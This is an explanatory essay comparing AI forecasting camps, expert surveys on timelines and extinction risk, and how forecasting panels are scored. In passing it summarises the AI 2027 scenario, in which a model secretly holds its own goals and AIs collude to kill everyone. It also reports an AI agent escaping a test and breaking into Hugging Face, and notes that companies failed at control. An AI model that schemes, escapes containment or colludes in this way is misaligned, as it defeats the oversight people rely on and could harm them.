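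The earlier stages can be slow too. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned superhuman chess in hours by playing against itself. Developers of driverless cars used a similar loop of practice and improvement, but they needed two decades because mistakes on a real road are dangerous. In Cotra and Narayanan's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Ajeya Cotra distinguishes between delays that occur because developers have to wait for real-world data and delays that occur because people may not want to be test subjects. Methods can also stall if researchers concentrate on fashionable ideas, as they did during the decades when most neglected neural networks.

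Reliability is the easiest of these limits to measure. The Berkman Klein Center (2026) describes a February paper in which Kapoor, Narayanan and others propose measuring it separately from accuracy. Suppose an agent completes 70% of its tasks correctly. If it always succeeds at the same tasks, a company can give it those and have people do the rest. If it fails at random, the chance that it does one job correctly five days in a row is 0.7⁵, or 17%. Ordinary benchmarks would give the agent the same score in either case. Narayanan's team tested models that three companies had released over about two years, and found that accuracy had risen dramatically but reliability by only five or ten percentage points.

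### Why they reject a sudden takeoff

In his keynote, Narayanan treated recursive self-improvement, humanlike AI, economic upheaval and superintelligence as separate developments, none of which guarantees another. Many people expect the first to bring the other three almost automatically, which he called "a little bit silly." A company might automate the search for faster and cheaper models, because a computer can check speed and cost. It would still need some way to reproduce scientific creativity, which nobody knows how to score. Even a brilliant AI couldn't cure cancer inside a data center, because clinical trials can need thousands of patients and take 10 to 15 years.

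Kapoor and Narayanan also reject the idea that intelligence is a scale on which AI will rise far above people. They focus on power, the ability to change one's environment, and point out that humans gained it through knowledge and tools, with little change in their biology. In their view, AI is another such tool, so better AI also makes the people who use it more capable.

They predict from this that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained teams with simple tools at forecasting events such as elections, and that it won't outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. They discount tests in which AI persuades people to give a £20 bonus to charity, because people often donate willingly, so an AI could outperform every professional fundraiser without disproving the second prediction.

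### Resilience or restriction

In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) accepted the thesis on slow economic change but considered the risks abnormal enough to justify extraordinary rules. Kapoor and Narayanan, replying in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, conceded that an attacker doesn't have to wait for an organization to adopt AI. Slow diffusion therefore offers no protection from a criminal with a hacking agent, and their case on misuse depends on whether AI can help defenders more than attackers.

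They want governments to invest in resilience, the capacity to withstand and adapt to harm. Examples include rewards for people who report software flaws, AI-assisted security tests for hospitals and power grids, and better screening of orders for synthetic biology. Their best precedent is software that finds security flaws automatically. It has outperformed unaided experts for years and anyone can download it, but it became mainly a tool for defense.

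The alternative is nonproliferation, or restricting who can build or obtain powerful AI. Nuclear nonproliferation was at least somewhat enforceable because bombs require enriched uranium. AI has no comparable bottleneck, and Kapoor and Narayanan say freely available models are only months behind the best ones. They expect governments to respond by tightening control over research and publication further and further. If someone then found a much cheaper way to train models, the restrictions would suddenly fail in a society that had neglected its other defenses.

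They admit that governments have done little to build resilience. By May 2026 they had seen no concrete federal action even on transparency and auditing, which both camps support. This inaction somewhat weakens their case against restrictions. If Congress is slow to strengthen hospitals and power grids, delaying the spread of dangerous models by a few months becomes more valuable, though only if someone uses that time to prepare.

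### AI 2027 and its changing dates

The scenario *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Scott Alexander and others, appeared two weeks before the normal-technology essay. It follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose AI agents automate first programming and then AI research. By the autumn of 2027, its newest model is a better researcher than any human and secretly has goals of its own. China has stolen an earlier model, so slowing down looks risky. The story has two endings. In one, OpenBrain races ahead, the American and Chinese AIs make a deal, and the AIs eventually kill everyone. In the other, the company slows down and builds systems it can oversee, and humanity survives with enormous power in the hands of a small committee.

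The title misled people about what the authors expected. In April 2025, none of the three who later gave dates had a median forecast as early as 2027 for "strong AGI," meaning AI that can do virtually everything people can, as well as top humans but faster and cheaper. Kokotajlo's median was 2028, and Lifland's and Larsen's were 2031. By November 2025 their medians had moved to 2030, 2035 and 2033 respectively. In 2026 the forecasts moved earlier, and Lifland and his colleagues predicted that in 2027 a company would have AI researchers more valuable than its human ones. That is a narrower milestone than strong AGI, so the dates aren't directly comparable.

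### The reply to the normal-technology essay

The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by Alexander and his colleagues, responds to Kapoor and Narayanan. Kapoor and Narayanan had surveyed about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behavior, such as estimates of criminal risk, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical methods. They also cited a sepsis warning system that missed two-thirds of cases once hospitals used it. They concluded that safety concerns slow the adoption of AI wherever mistakes have serious consequences. Alexander and his colleagues think this evidence covers only the most careful institutions, and that the most reckless adopters will determine how fast AI spreads.

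In July 2025, after an untested update, the chatbot on the social network X called itself "MechaHitler." X briefly took it down, then restored it, and millions of people kept asking it questions. The AI Futures Project also cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. A chatbot is easy to consult because it resembles a human assistant, so individuals can adopt it without their employers having to buy anything or give permission.

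Narayanan and Kapoor replied to this argument with an American Medical Association survey in which only about 12% of doctors had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. Most of the other uses were mundane, such as transcribing notes. The surveys seem to have counted different things, and neither shows how often a doctor changed a treatment because of a chatbot's answer. A second opinion can also make care safer, since even an unreliable system may flag an error. The AI Futures Project is right that people can use AI in consequential work without official approval, but that doesn't mean doctors have handed over their decisions.

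On limits to the speed of AI progress, the AI Futures Project points out that a teenager can learn to drive in a few months, so learning to drive doesn't inherently take two decades. AI needs more practice because it learns less from each example, and that could improve. One reader who had taught people to ride motorcycles objected that beginners often make the right movements without any instruction. Evolution may already have provided much of their training, in which case the comparison makes people seem to learn from less practice than they really do.

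The reply also defends preparing for dangers that lack a track record. In March 2020 the economist Tyler Cowen contrasted people who extrapolated the spread of the coronavirus with people who trusted that the world rarely changes so much, and the extrapolators were right. One case can't show that extrapolation is usually right, and the reply also mentions the 1910 panic over Halley's Comet, when the worriers were wrong.

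### What the two camps agreed on

Participants in a two-day workshop in July 2025 looked for strongly held disagreements about the next few years and found none. The workshop led to *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025), which lists 11 points of agreement. Both camps want independent audits, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government. Both say that nobody has solved alignment and that current AI shouldn't have autonomous control over critical systems. They would also consider a secret intelligence explosion dangerous.

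Their most important agreement is that AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI arrives, and that strong AGI arriving within a decade would not be normal at all. Such a system would, by definition, be as reliable and adaptable as the best people. It could learn an organization's habits and take on new tasks as quickly as they appeared, which would remove many of the delays in the four-stage chain. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that their view would be wrong if this happened. They can expect slow change despite rapid gains in capability only if those gains stop short of strong AGI for a good while.

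| Question | Concerns | Normal technology | AI 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can a company develop strong AGI mainly in its lab? | Capability | No, it needs feedback from real use | Yes, probably within a decade |
| Would automated AI research lead to superintelligence? | Capability | No, outside bottlenecks would remain | Yes, probably quickly |
| Can AI far outperform people who use AI? | Capability | In few real-world tasks | In most fields, eventually |
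| How fast do organizations change once AI can do the work? | Diffusion | Over decades | Much faster where it matters most |
| Whose adoption sets the pace? | Diffusion | Institutions that must avoid mistakes | AI companies, government and the military |

Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* also singles out the question of whether AGI can be developed in a lab alone. If AI needs years of practice in hospitals and courtrooms to become fully capable, slow adoption will hold back its capabilities. If it doesn't, a company could build a very powerful system while most of the economy still used AI for minor tasks such as editing emails.

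Economists disagree about diffusion too. More than 200 researchers and economists, including 15 Nobel laureates, signed *We Must Act Now*, which warns that AI could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, over "a vastly shorter time frame." Geekway's *Why I Didn't Sign the AI Open Letter* accepts the claim about the size of the change but not the one about its speed.

### Adoption and jobs by late 2026

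In slides for a talk that shares its title with the essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan cites an August 2024 survey in which about 40% of US adults had used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. The essay puts the resulting gain in labor productivity at 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, which implies that people produced about a quarter more in an hour with AI than in an hour without it. At that rate, using AI for half of all work hours would raise productivity by 12.5%, even if models didn't improve. The survey illustrates well the gap between having access to AI and changing how people work, but it is poor evidence about 2026 because it predates the spread of coding agents.

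Some obstacles have also disappeared quickly. Narayanan and Kapoor report that almost a year after OpenAI released models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users chose one on a given day. GPT-5 then began selecting such models automatically, and their use rose dramatically. This supports the idea that products matter as much as models, but it also shows that a single design decision can remove a barrier that looked like stubborn habit.

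AI companies have changed their own work much faster than most other organizations. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes staff who wrote code by hand until 2023, then copied short snippets from chatbots, and by 2025 or 2026 had agents writing entire files. If the AI Futures Project is right that adoption inside these companies matters most, slow adoption by banks and schools is weak evidence against a coming takeoff. METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed supports the same conclusion.

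The job figures are more favorable to the normal-technology view. According to Kapoor and Narayanan's summary of his May 2026 essay, Thompson found average economic growth, unemployment below 5%, and rising employment and wages even in jobs that had seemed vulnerable. Narayanan adds that the number of radiologists has grown and that translator employment is roughly stable, although AI nearly matched human translators almost a decade ago. He estimates that coding and debugging were only about a third of a software engineer's work. Making that third ten times faster saves 30% of the engineer's time, which companies may use to build more software.

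Like Vice President Vance, Narayanan cites bank tellers, but teller jobs later declined, so stable employment years after a new technology appears doesn't guarantee that the jobs will last. The 2026 figures also don't show which camp is right, because both expected in their joint statement that people would still do most jobs in early 2029.

### Safety, autonomy and what the authors now say

The break-ins by AI agents in the summer of 2026 are harder to reconcile with the normal-technology view. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that risks arise "when AI is deployed, not when it is developed." But the OpenAI agent that broke into Hugging Face escaped from a test, before any customer had adopted it. They also wrote that controlling AI without solving alignment "doesn't even seem particularly hard." They could fairly answer that the companies neglected precautions the essay recommends, such as giving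 a system access only to what it needs for its task. Even so, control was evidently hard enough that leading AI companies failed at it.

In some ways, AI has also advanced faster than both camps expected. The joint statement said that before strong AGI, AI wouldn't be able to work on its own for long periods. Six months later, Kapoor, Narayanan and three coauthors examined Google's claim that its agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916.92. They criticized the claim sharply because the prompt ran to thousands of lines and Google hadn't reported checking for copied code. But they also saw growing evidence that agents can work on certain kinds of tasks for very long periods without getting stuck.

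The joint statement also predicted that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to discover new science independently. By November 2026, Anthropic's newest model had solved two open problems in the physics of black holes. People may have chosen the problems, so it is debatable whether the model worked independently, but the prediction already looks too cautious.

*AI Is Not Normal Technology* (2026), a critique on the forum LessWrong, suggests that the original essay remains popular mainly because people would like it to be true. The essay's authors have since changed their position somewhat. In 2025 they thought researchers were nowhere close to recursive self-improvement, though they admitted that achieving it would make their thesis more likely to be wrong. In July 2026 Narayanan called it achievable in the lab and defended the framework as correct "unless and until" a discontinuity occurs,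 giving self-improvement as an example. He still expects economic change to take decades, because companies, courts and hospitals would have to reorganize even if AI began to build its own successors.

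## How AI researchers are surveyed about future progress

A legislator who can't choose between Narayanan's forecast and Kokotajlo's may reasonably ask what AI researchers as a whole expect. The figures usually cited come from AI Impacts, a Berkeley research group that has surveyed them four times. It ran the latest survey in 2024 but doesn't seem to have published the results. In July 2025, AlexChalk (2025) asked a forum for recent figures in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* Katja Grace, who leads the project, replied that hers "should be out soon." AI Impacts' *FAQ*, which she published in October 2025, still listed them as coming soon. The available figures therefore date from October 2023, when ChatGPT was less than a year old.

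### From an invitation to a date

For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace, Stewart and colleagues invited everyone they could reach who had published in 2022 at one of five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal. They collected about 21,800 names and found 18,459 working email addresses. To avoid attracting mainly people who worry about AI, they described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. In a pilot, they offered some researchers $50 and others nothing. Those offered money replied much more often, so the team then offered $50 to everyone. In total, 2,778 people, or 15%, took part.

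Anyone who answered a question about dates supplied three points, such as a 10% chance within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 60. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to each person's points, which gave a probability for every year. Then they averaged the curves:

*F*(*t*) = (*F*₁(*t*) + *F*₂(*t*) + … + *F*ₙ(*t*)) / *n*

Here *F*ᵢ(*t*) is the chance that person *i* gives to reaching the milestone by year *t*, and *n* is the number of people. The headline date is the year in which *F* reaches 50%.

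Suppose three researchers put the chance of some milestone by 2047 at 95%, 45% and 10%. The average is 50%, so the headline date is 2047, although two of the three think the milestone probably won't have arrived by then. The headline date is easily mistaken for a typical researcher's answer. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, calls the survey's best-known date a "median estimate." Averaging the researchers' probabilities is defensible, but other methods would give other dates. According to *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, Tom Adamczewski has published code that lets anyone analyze the answers differently.

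### Every task or every occupation

Grace and colleagues asked in two ways when machines would outperform people. They asked one group about "high-level machine intelligence," which arrives when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They asked another group about "full automation of labor," which arrives when machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply. Both groups were supposed to consider when such machines would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted them.

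| What machines can do better and more cheaply | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 50% chance by, in the 2022 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task | 2027 | 2047 | 2060 |
| Every occupation | 2037 | 2116 | 2164 |

An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. The two forecast dates should therefore be close together, but they are 69 years apart. This is a framing effect, a change in answers caused by the wording or form of a question. Chance can't easily explain the gap, because AI Impacts assigned people to the questions at random and also found gaps of more than 60 years in 2016 and 2022.

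Grace and colleagues don't know why the questions about tasks and occupations drew different answers. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. People also reached the occupation question only after estimating automation dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and after naming a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about particular jobs may have brought obstacles to mind. The jobs they named most often were in computing and mathematics, well ahead of health care and management. Programming was one of the first kinds of office work that AI changed a great deal, so these experts may have overestimated how hard their own work is to automate.

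A smaller change in the question's wording also moved the dates. Half of the researchers gave the year by which a milestone would have a 50% chance of arriving, and the other half gave its chance of arriving within 10, 20 or 40 years. For machines that can do every task, the first method put the 50% date 17 years away and the second put it 34 years away. Grace and colleagues gave both methods equal weight because nobody knows which is more accurate. The resulting date of 2047 combines estimates of roughly 2040 and 2057, and a senator who quotes it alone also omits the 2116 estimate for automating every occupation.

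Researchers' forecasts also change with the news. Between 2016 and 2022, the date by which they gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task came forward by one year. In the next 14 months, which included the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4, it came forward by 13 years. It is sensible to revise a forecast after a surprise, but this means a 2023 survey can't show what researchers think after the surprises of 2026. Their views on what would happen after machines reached that level barely changed. In all three surveys, the median researcher gave a 20% chance that global technological progress would speed up dramatically within two years of that point.

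### Forecasts that have already met the facts

In 2023, researchers gave AI a 50% chance of proving theorems worthy of today's top mathematics journals by 2045, and of solving a famous open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, by 2050. In May 2026, according to The Decoder, a news site about AI, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture Paul Erdős made in 1946. In November, the Riemann hypothesis, a Millennium Prize problem, was proved using AI. The researchers' dates were about 19 and 24 years too late.

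One leap in mathematical ability probably produced both results, so they are not two independent failures. They also provide little evidence about physical work, such as wiring a new house, which the researchers put 17 years away. But they are hard to reconcile with the idea that AI researchers always exaggerate future progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* acknowledged that a later panel made a similar mistake about programming. The panel's median expert expected the best score on one hard test to be 14% in 2026 and 33% in 2030, but a model reached 33% on one set of the problems soon after the survey closed.

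The researchers may also have misjudged what drives progress. Grace and colleagues asked how much slower progress would have been over the previous decade with half as much of each input. On average, respondents thought cheaper computing had mattered most, and better algorithms and researchers' effort had mattered least. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic now says algorithms have dominated in recent years. The respondents and Kaplan could both be right about different periods. An unusual number of respondents also answered 0% or 100%, which suggests that some had misunderstood the question.

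### The 5% chance of extinction

Grace and colleagues asked three groups of AI researchers different versions of a question about the chance of human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species." Press reports often leave out disempowerment and report the result as a 5% chance of human extinction.

| What would cause it | People who answered | Median | Mean |
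|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The second row should not be higher than the first. Losing control of AI is only one way AI could end humanity, so it can't be more likely than all the ways combined. Naming a specific way for things to go wrong probably made disaster easier to imagine. Setting a limit of 100 years should have lowered the answers, but the median stayed the same.

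A related study by Karger and colleagues found a much larger framing effect. College graduates who first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X" gave estimates of extinction from AI nearly a million times lower than those of people who answered in the ordinary way. In the *FAQ*, Grace replies that researchers who meant a tiny number would have entered 0% or 1%, not 5%, and that those who had thought a lot about the subject gave similar or somewhat higher numbers. Her reply is persuasive about typing errors, but less so about whether anyone, expert or not, has a stable opinion on such a question.

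Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers about the long-run effects of high-level machine intelligence, and 68% of respondents thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones. Nearly half of those optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. Politicians can therefore accurately cite the survey as evidence that AI researchers are hopeful or that they are worried.

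### The researchers who did not answer

A reader of Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) suspected that researchers who see little danger in AI had not bothered to open the survey. A calculation shows how much room there is for this kind of bias. Let *r* be the share of invited people who answered, and *x* the share of them who hold some view. The true share *s* among everyone invited must satisfy

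*r* × *x* ≤ *s* ≤ *r* × *x* + (1 − *r*)

The lower limit is the share if none of the people who didn't respond hold the view, and the upper limit is the share if they all do. For the question about long-run effects, 2,704 of the 18,459 people answered, a response rate of 14.6%, and 57.8% of those who answered gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. The true share lies between 8.5% and 94%. Neither extreme is plausible, but the response rate alone can't narrow the range.

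Grace also notes that about 95% of the people who started the survey finished it, so few quit over the questions about extinction. Only about 10% said they were particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Among people who had thought little or very little about the subject, the median estimate of the chance of extinction or disempowerment was still 5%. This is good evidence that the result did not come from worried researchers being more likely to take the survey. It is weaker evidence against the possibility that dismissive researchers stayed away, because even the respondents who had barely thought about the subject had agreed to answer questions about AI's future. In 2024 AI Impacts asked people who had declined the survey why they did so. Only 12 replied, and two of them wanted to avoid consequences they expected from such research, such as more attention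 to long-term risks.

Surveyors often compare the age, sex or employer of those who answered with those who didn't, but this is a weak check for bias. In a 2019 survey, *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) found that 91% of respondents and 89% of non-respondents were men, but the two groups could still have held different opinions. In AI Impacts' survey, people who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were less likely to answer. Those who did answer expected high-level machine intelligence 11 years earlier than other respondents, so a more representative sample might have produced an earlier date.

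AI Impacts' methods are much better than those of some surveys that shaped the debate. Before his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom polled AI researchers with Vincent Müller. In their invitation, reprinted in *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Bostrom and Müller, 2025), they told researchers that the results would appear in the book and gave its title. They also asked people who thought the exercise "futile or misguided" to reply, but the title could still have put off researchers who disliked talk of superintelligence.

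### A survey about methods, often quoted as one about speed

According to *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*, 76% of respondents to a survey by AAAI (2025), a scientific society for AI researchers, thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that scaling up current approaches would achieve AGI. Skeptics like this figure, which comes from a report that also includes work by 24 experienced researchers on 17 topics. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* describes both the researchers' work and the survey, which had 475 respondents. About two-thirds were academics and a fifth worked for companies.

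The AAAI survey asked whether scaling up current AI approaches would produce AGI. It did not ask when AGI would arrive or how quickly AI would improve in the meantime. Yet Landymore, in *Majority of AI Researchers Say Tech Industry Is Pouring Billions*, told readers that the industry's money was going into a "dead end." *Even after GPT-4, AI researchers forecasted a 50% chance of*, a forum post, put the survey's 76% figure next to AI Impacts' dates as though the two surveys measured the same thing.

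The chance of AGI by a given year, say 2040, has two parts:

P(AGI by 2040) = P(scaling alone produces it by 2040) + P(new methods produce it by 2040)

In a hypothetical example, two professors each give the first part 15%. One thinks the missing ideas will come quickly and gives the second part 50%, for a total of 65%. The other thinks they will take generations and gives it 5%, for a total of 20%. Both would answer "unlikely" to AAAI's question. "Unlikely" is also vague. AI Impacts used it for a chance of 10 to 40%, and if the professors in AAAI's sample used it the same way, many of them thought there was a real chance that scaling would be enough.

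Companies now use reinforcement learning as well as scaling, so the 76% could be right about scaling and AI could still have improved as fast as it did in 2026. The survey is still some evidence for later dates, since people who think important ideas are missing usually expect a longer wait. The AAAI report also listed weaknesses of AI at the time, including poor long-term planning and an inability to keep learning. Agents that can finish a week's work have since weakened the point about planning.

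Survey organizers can misinterpret the answers to their own questions. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts what share of its panel would say in 2030 that progress had been rapid, then presented the average answer, 23%, as the probability of rapid progress. *Introducing LEAP* describes how the institute corrected its report after critics objected.

### Experts, employees and the public

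In April 2025 the Pew Research Center published *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, which compares 1,013 AI experts in the United States with 5,410 adults. Of the experts, 56% expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, against 17% of the public. Some 39% of experts and 64% of the public expected AI to lead to fewer jobs. Pew was measuring hope and worry rather than how fast people expected AI to progress, and someone who expects very rapid progress could answer either way. The experts' 56% also depends on the share of men in the sample. Among the experts, 63% of men and 36% of women expected a positive effect, so the figure for a group with equal numbers of each would have been about 50%.

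Anthropic's survey addresses the speed of AI progress much more directly. The company put mostly the same questions to its staff and to US adults in August 2026 (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, *The AI expectations gap*, 2026). Among staff, 91% expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of adults. More than half of staff, but only 5% of US workers, thought AI could do at least 80% of their current work by then. According to *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a summary on a Korean programmers' forum, the survey covered 1,334 staff and 10,980 adults, and the two groups had similar views of what AI could already do.

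Among both the public and Anthropic's staff, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong in the two groups. When the researchers put each person's answers into an economic model, the median adult's beliefs implied that the US economy would grow by 5.4% in 2030, while the median Anthropic employee's implied growth of 17.1%. Beliefs about how much time AI saves contributed most to the difference. Among adults who use AI at work, 26% said it cuts a task to a quarter of the time or less, compared with 59% of Anthropic's staff.

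Anthropic's employees may expect more because they know more. They use the newest models all day, on the kind of work that AI does best. But they also tend to own shares in the company, which had filed to go public, as LeoDex's *Anthropic Survey* noted, and many of them joined because they already expected powerful AI. Knowledge, money and self-selection would all push their answers in the same direction, so we can't tell from the 91% which of them produced it. The agreement about present abilities is weak evidence that employees aren't simply talking up their product, since they would probably exaggerate what it can do now as well. But outsiders can check claims about the present, which leaves less room to exaggerate them.

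### Whose opinion should count

Academics also have interests that could affect their answers. A professor without a data center can't compete with OpenAI at scaling, and one whose grant depends on another approach benefits if scaling isn't enough. Nobody has shown that these interests influenced AAAI's respondents, or that owning shares influenced Anthropic's staff. It makes sense to ask both groups and look closely at any answer they share. In AI Impacts' survey, industry and university researchers both gave a median chance of extinction or disempowerment of at least 5%, so the type of employer apparently didn't determine their answers to that question.

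AI developers know the most about the next model, but they have no special knowledge of how hospitals buy software or how wages respond when a task becomes cheap. Economists and sociologists study those things, though many of them learn about new models no earlier than everyone else. The Forecasting Research Institute (2026) surveyed 69 leading economists, 52 AI specialists, 38 accurate forecasters and 401 members of the public about AI's economic effects. Surveying several professions shows whether they disagree about the technology or about what society will do with it, which a survey of AI researchers alone can't show.

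Anthropic (2026) surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans in late 2025. By LeoDex's account, 15% trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, and 43% trusted independent experts. But independent experts can depend on the companies for evidence. METR could assess Anthropic's progress in October only because the company let it see evidence that the public can't.

### Should politicians defer to AI experts?

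In May 2023, hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed a statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. Less than two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres cited the developers' warnings and proposed steps toward global rules for AI. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) criticize him for presenting the view of one part of a divided field as the view of experts in general.

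They accept that there are good reasons to defer. Rules for AI won't work unless the companies and scientists who build it cooperate. Most people, including most politicians, understand the technology poorly and rely on metaphors and cues from people they trust. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, told Congress that policy discussions often treat AGI as science fiction or marketing, while the engineers pursue it as a serious goal. A senator relying on intuition in 2023 would probably have predicted AI's progress in mathematics less accurately than the researchers did.

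Fisher and Severini argue against deferring to AI researchers on the big forecasts, which depend on questions that computer scientists aren't trained to judge. They write that anyone who believes AGI will soon transform society has to take a position on whether intelligence can exist outside biology, how far ahead anyone can predict technology, and whether innovation will speed up, hold steady or stall. The last question is partly one for economists, and one study they cite estimates that research productivity has been halving about every 13 years because new ideas are getting harder to find. An AI researcher who extrapolates from the past five years of model releases may not know of that result.

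Fisher and Severini also think that surveys can disguise the problem. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom rejected older arguments about the Singularity and relied on polls of researchers instead. But many of those researchers may already have believed in the Singularity because of the older arguments, in which case the polls were not independent of them. Fisher and Severini note that about 68% of the researchers came from conferences that the pollsters had run. This criticism applies much less to AI Impacts, which wrote to nearly everyone who had published at the main venues and found that most of those who answered had no particular interest in the subject.

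Scholars of long-run change haven't made better predictions. Fisher and Severini describe Theodore Modis, who has spent decades fitting S-shaped curves to history. In 2005 he expected internet use to level off at about 72%, but in the United States it is now around 92%. Fisher and Severini propose bringing in more philosophers, historians and political theorists, which would widen the range of assumptions that people question but wouldn't necessarily make the forecasts more accurate.

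The case against deference is strongest for forecasts that reach decades ahead and weakest for the next year or two. The people testing the next model are the right people to ask whether it will find flaws in hospital software, since answering that doesn't require a philosophy of history. Their stake in the answer is a reason to have someone independent repeat the test. In a 2026 Council on Foreign Relations survey, experts named regulatory capture as one of their top concerns, fearing that AI labs would gain power over the governments meant to oversee them. A committee that takes all its technical advice from the companies runs that risk even if the advice is honest.

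Politicians deciding how fast AI should progress have no expert consensus to defer to. When Grace and colleagues asked what speed of progress over the next five years would make researchers most optimistic for humanity, 35% chose slower than the current speed, 27% chose the current speed and 38% chose faster.

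## How forecasting panels are scored and weighed

A legislator choosing between experts would like to know which ones have been right before. Surveys like AI Impacts' are little help, because most of their questions are about distent events and they don't rank respondents by past accuracy. The Forecasting Research Institute pays people for forecasts and scores each forecaster once the outcomes are known. Through its main AI project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), it has questioned the same group about once a month since June 2025.

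### Who takes part and who settles the questions

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy researchers. The institute looked for people a policymaker might consult, such as highly cited authors and staff who had worked on leading models. It added 60 superforecasters, most of whom had finished in the top 2% of a US intelligence agency's forecasting tournament, and about 1,400 members of the public. Experts who complete every survey earn $2,000 a year, and accurate forecasters can also win prizes. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey, and the median superforecaster spent 90.

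Of the roughly 4,000 experts on the institute's lists, 280 (7%) completed a survey. Employees of top AI companies were 18% of those invited but 8% of those who answered. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement that worries a lot about AI, were 14% of those invited and 28% of those who answered. When Murphy and colleagues gave more weight to the underrepresented groups, the main results barely changed. This weighting corrects for the size of each group, but it can't show whether the company employees who didn't answer had different opinions from the few who did.

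Every question the institute plans to score comes with rules for settling it. One question in LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) was whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem. The median expert put the chance at 10% by the end of 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. For the answer to count as yes, the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prizes, must credibly report that someone has found a solution. If people solved the problem with AI's help, at least three of five mathematicians on a panel must also agree that the AI-assisted part was original, important and probably impossible without AI.

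Panelists can see how others answered, and the institute plans to repeat some questions each year. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* suggests that asking the same people again may help separate real changes of mind from noise. A survey of different people can't do that, because its average can move even when nobody has changed their mind.

### Scoring a single forecast

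The institute scores probabilities with the Brier score:

Brier score = (forecast − outcome)²

A forecast's score is the squared difference between the probability given and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who gives 5% to an event that happens scores (0.05 − 1)² = 0.9025. Someone who gives it 50% scores 0.25 whether or not it happens.

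The squaring gives people a reason to be honest. Suppose a forecaster really believes that an event has a 20% chance. If she reports 20%, she can expect an average score of

0.2 × (0.2 − 1)² + 0.8 × (0.2 − 0)² = 0.16

A forecaster who thinks an event has a 20% chance of happening gets her best expected Brier score, 0.16, by reporting 20% (lower scores are better). Her expected score rises to about 0.18 if she reports 5% to look bold, and to 0.25 if she reports 50% to be safe. Murphy and colleagues acknowledge that large prizes for the top performers can weaken this incentive to report honestly, because they encourage people to gamble on extreme answers.

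A bad score on one question doesn't prove that the forecast was bad, and it takes many questions to tell a poor forecaster from an unlucky one. If someone gives 5% to each of 20 events and one of them happens, the average score is 0.0475, far better than the 0.25 they would get by saying 50% every time.

The rules for settling a question can matter as much as the event. On November 20, 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Anthropic's Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). The proof is about 17 million lines of code, and two organizations that work on proof-checking software endorsed it the next day. Alpöge credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. If the Clay Institute and the five mathematicians agree by the end of 2027, the median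 expert's 10% forecast will score 0.81. If the Clay Institute takes a few months longer, the same forecast will score 0.01 for the same proof.

Many of the panelists who gave low numbers pointed out that the Clay Institute waits at least two years after publication before it awards a prize, which they thought made the early dates almost impossible whatever AI could do. LEAP's question requires only a credible report, not an award, so they may have been too strict. Either way, the 10% was partly a forecast of when the institute would award a prize, and it understates what the panel thought of AI's mathematical ability.

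### Combining many forecasts into one

Suppose three people give an event chances of 1%, 10% and 50%. Their mean is about 20% and their median is 10%. A third method averages the odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The three people's odds are 1/99, 1/9 and 1. Multiplying them and taking the cube root gives the geometric mean:

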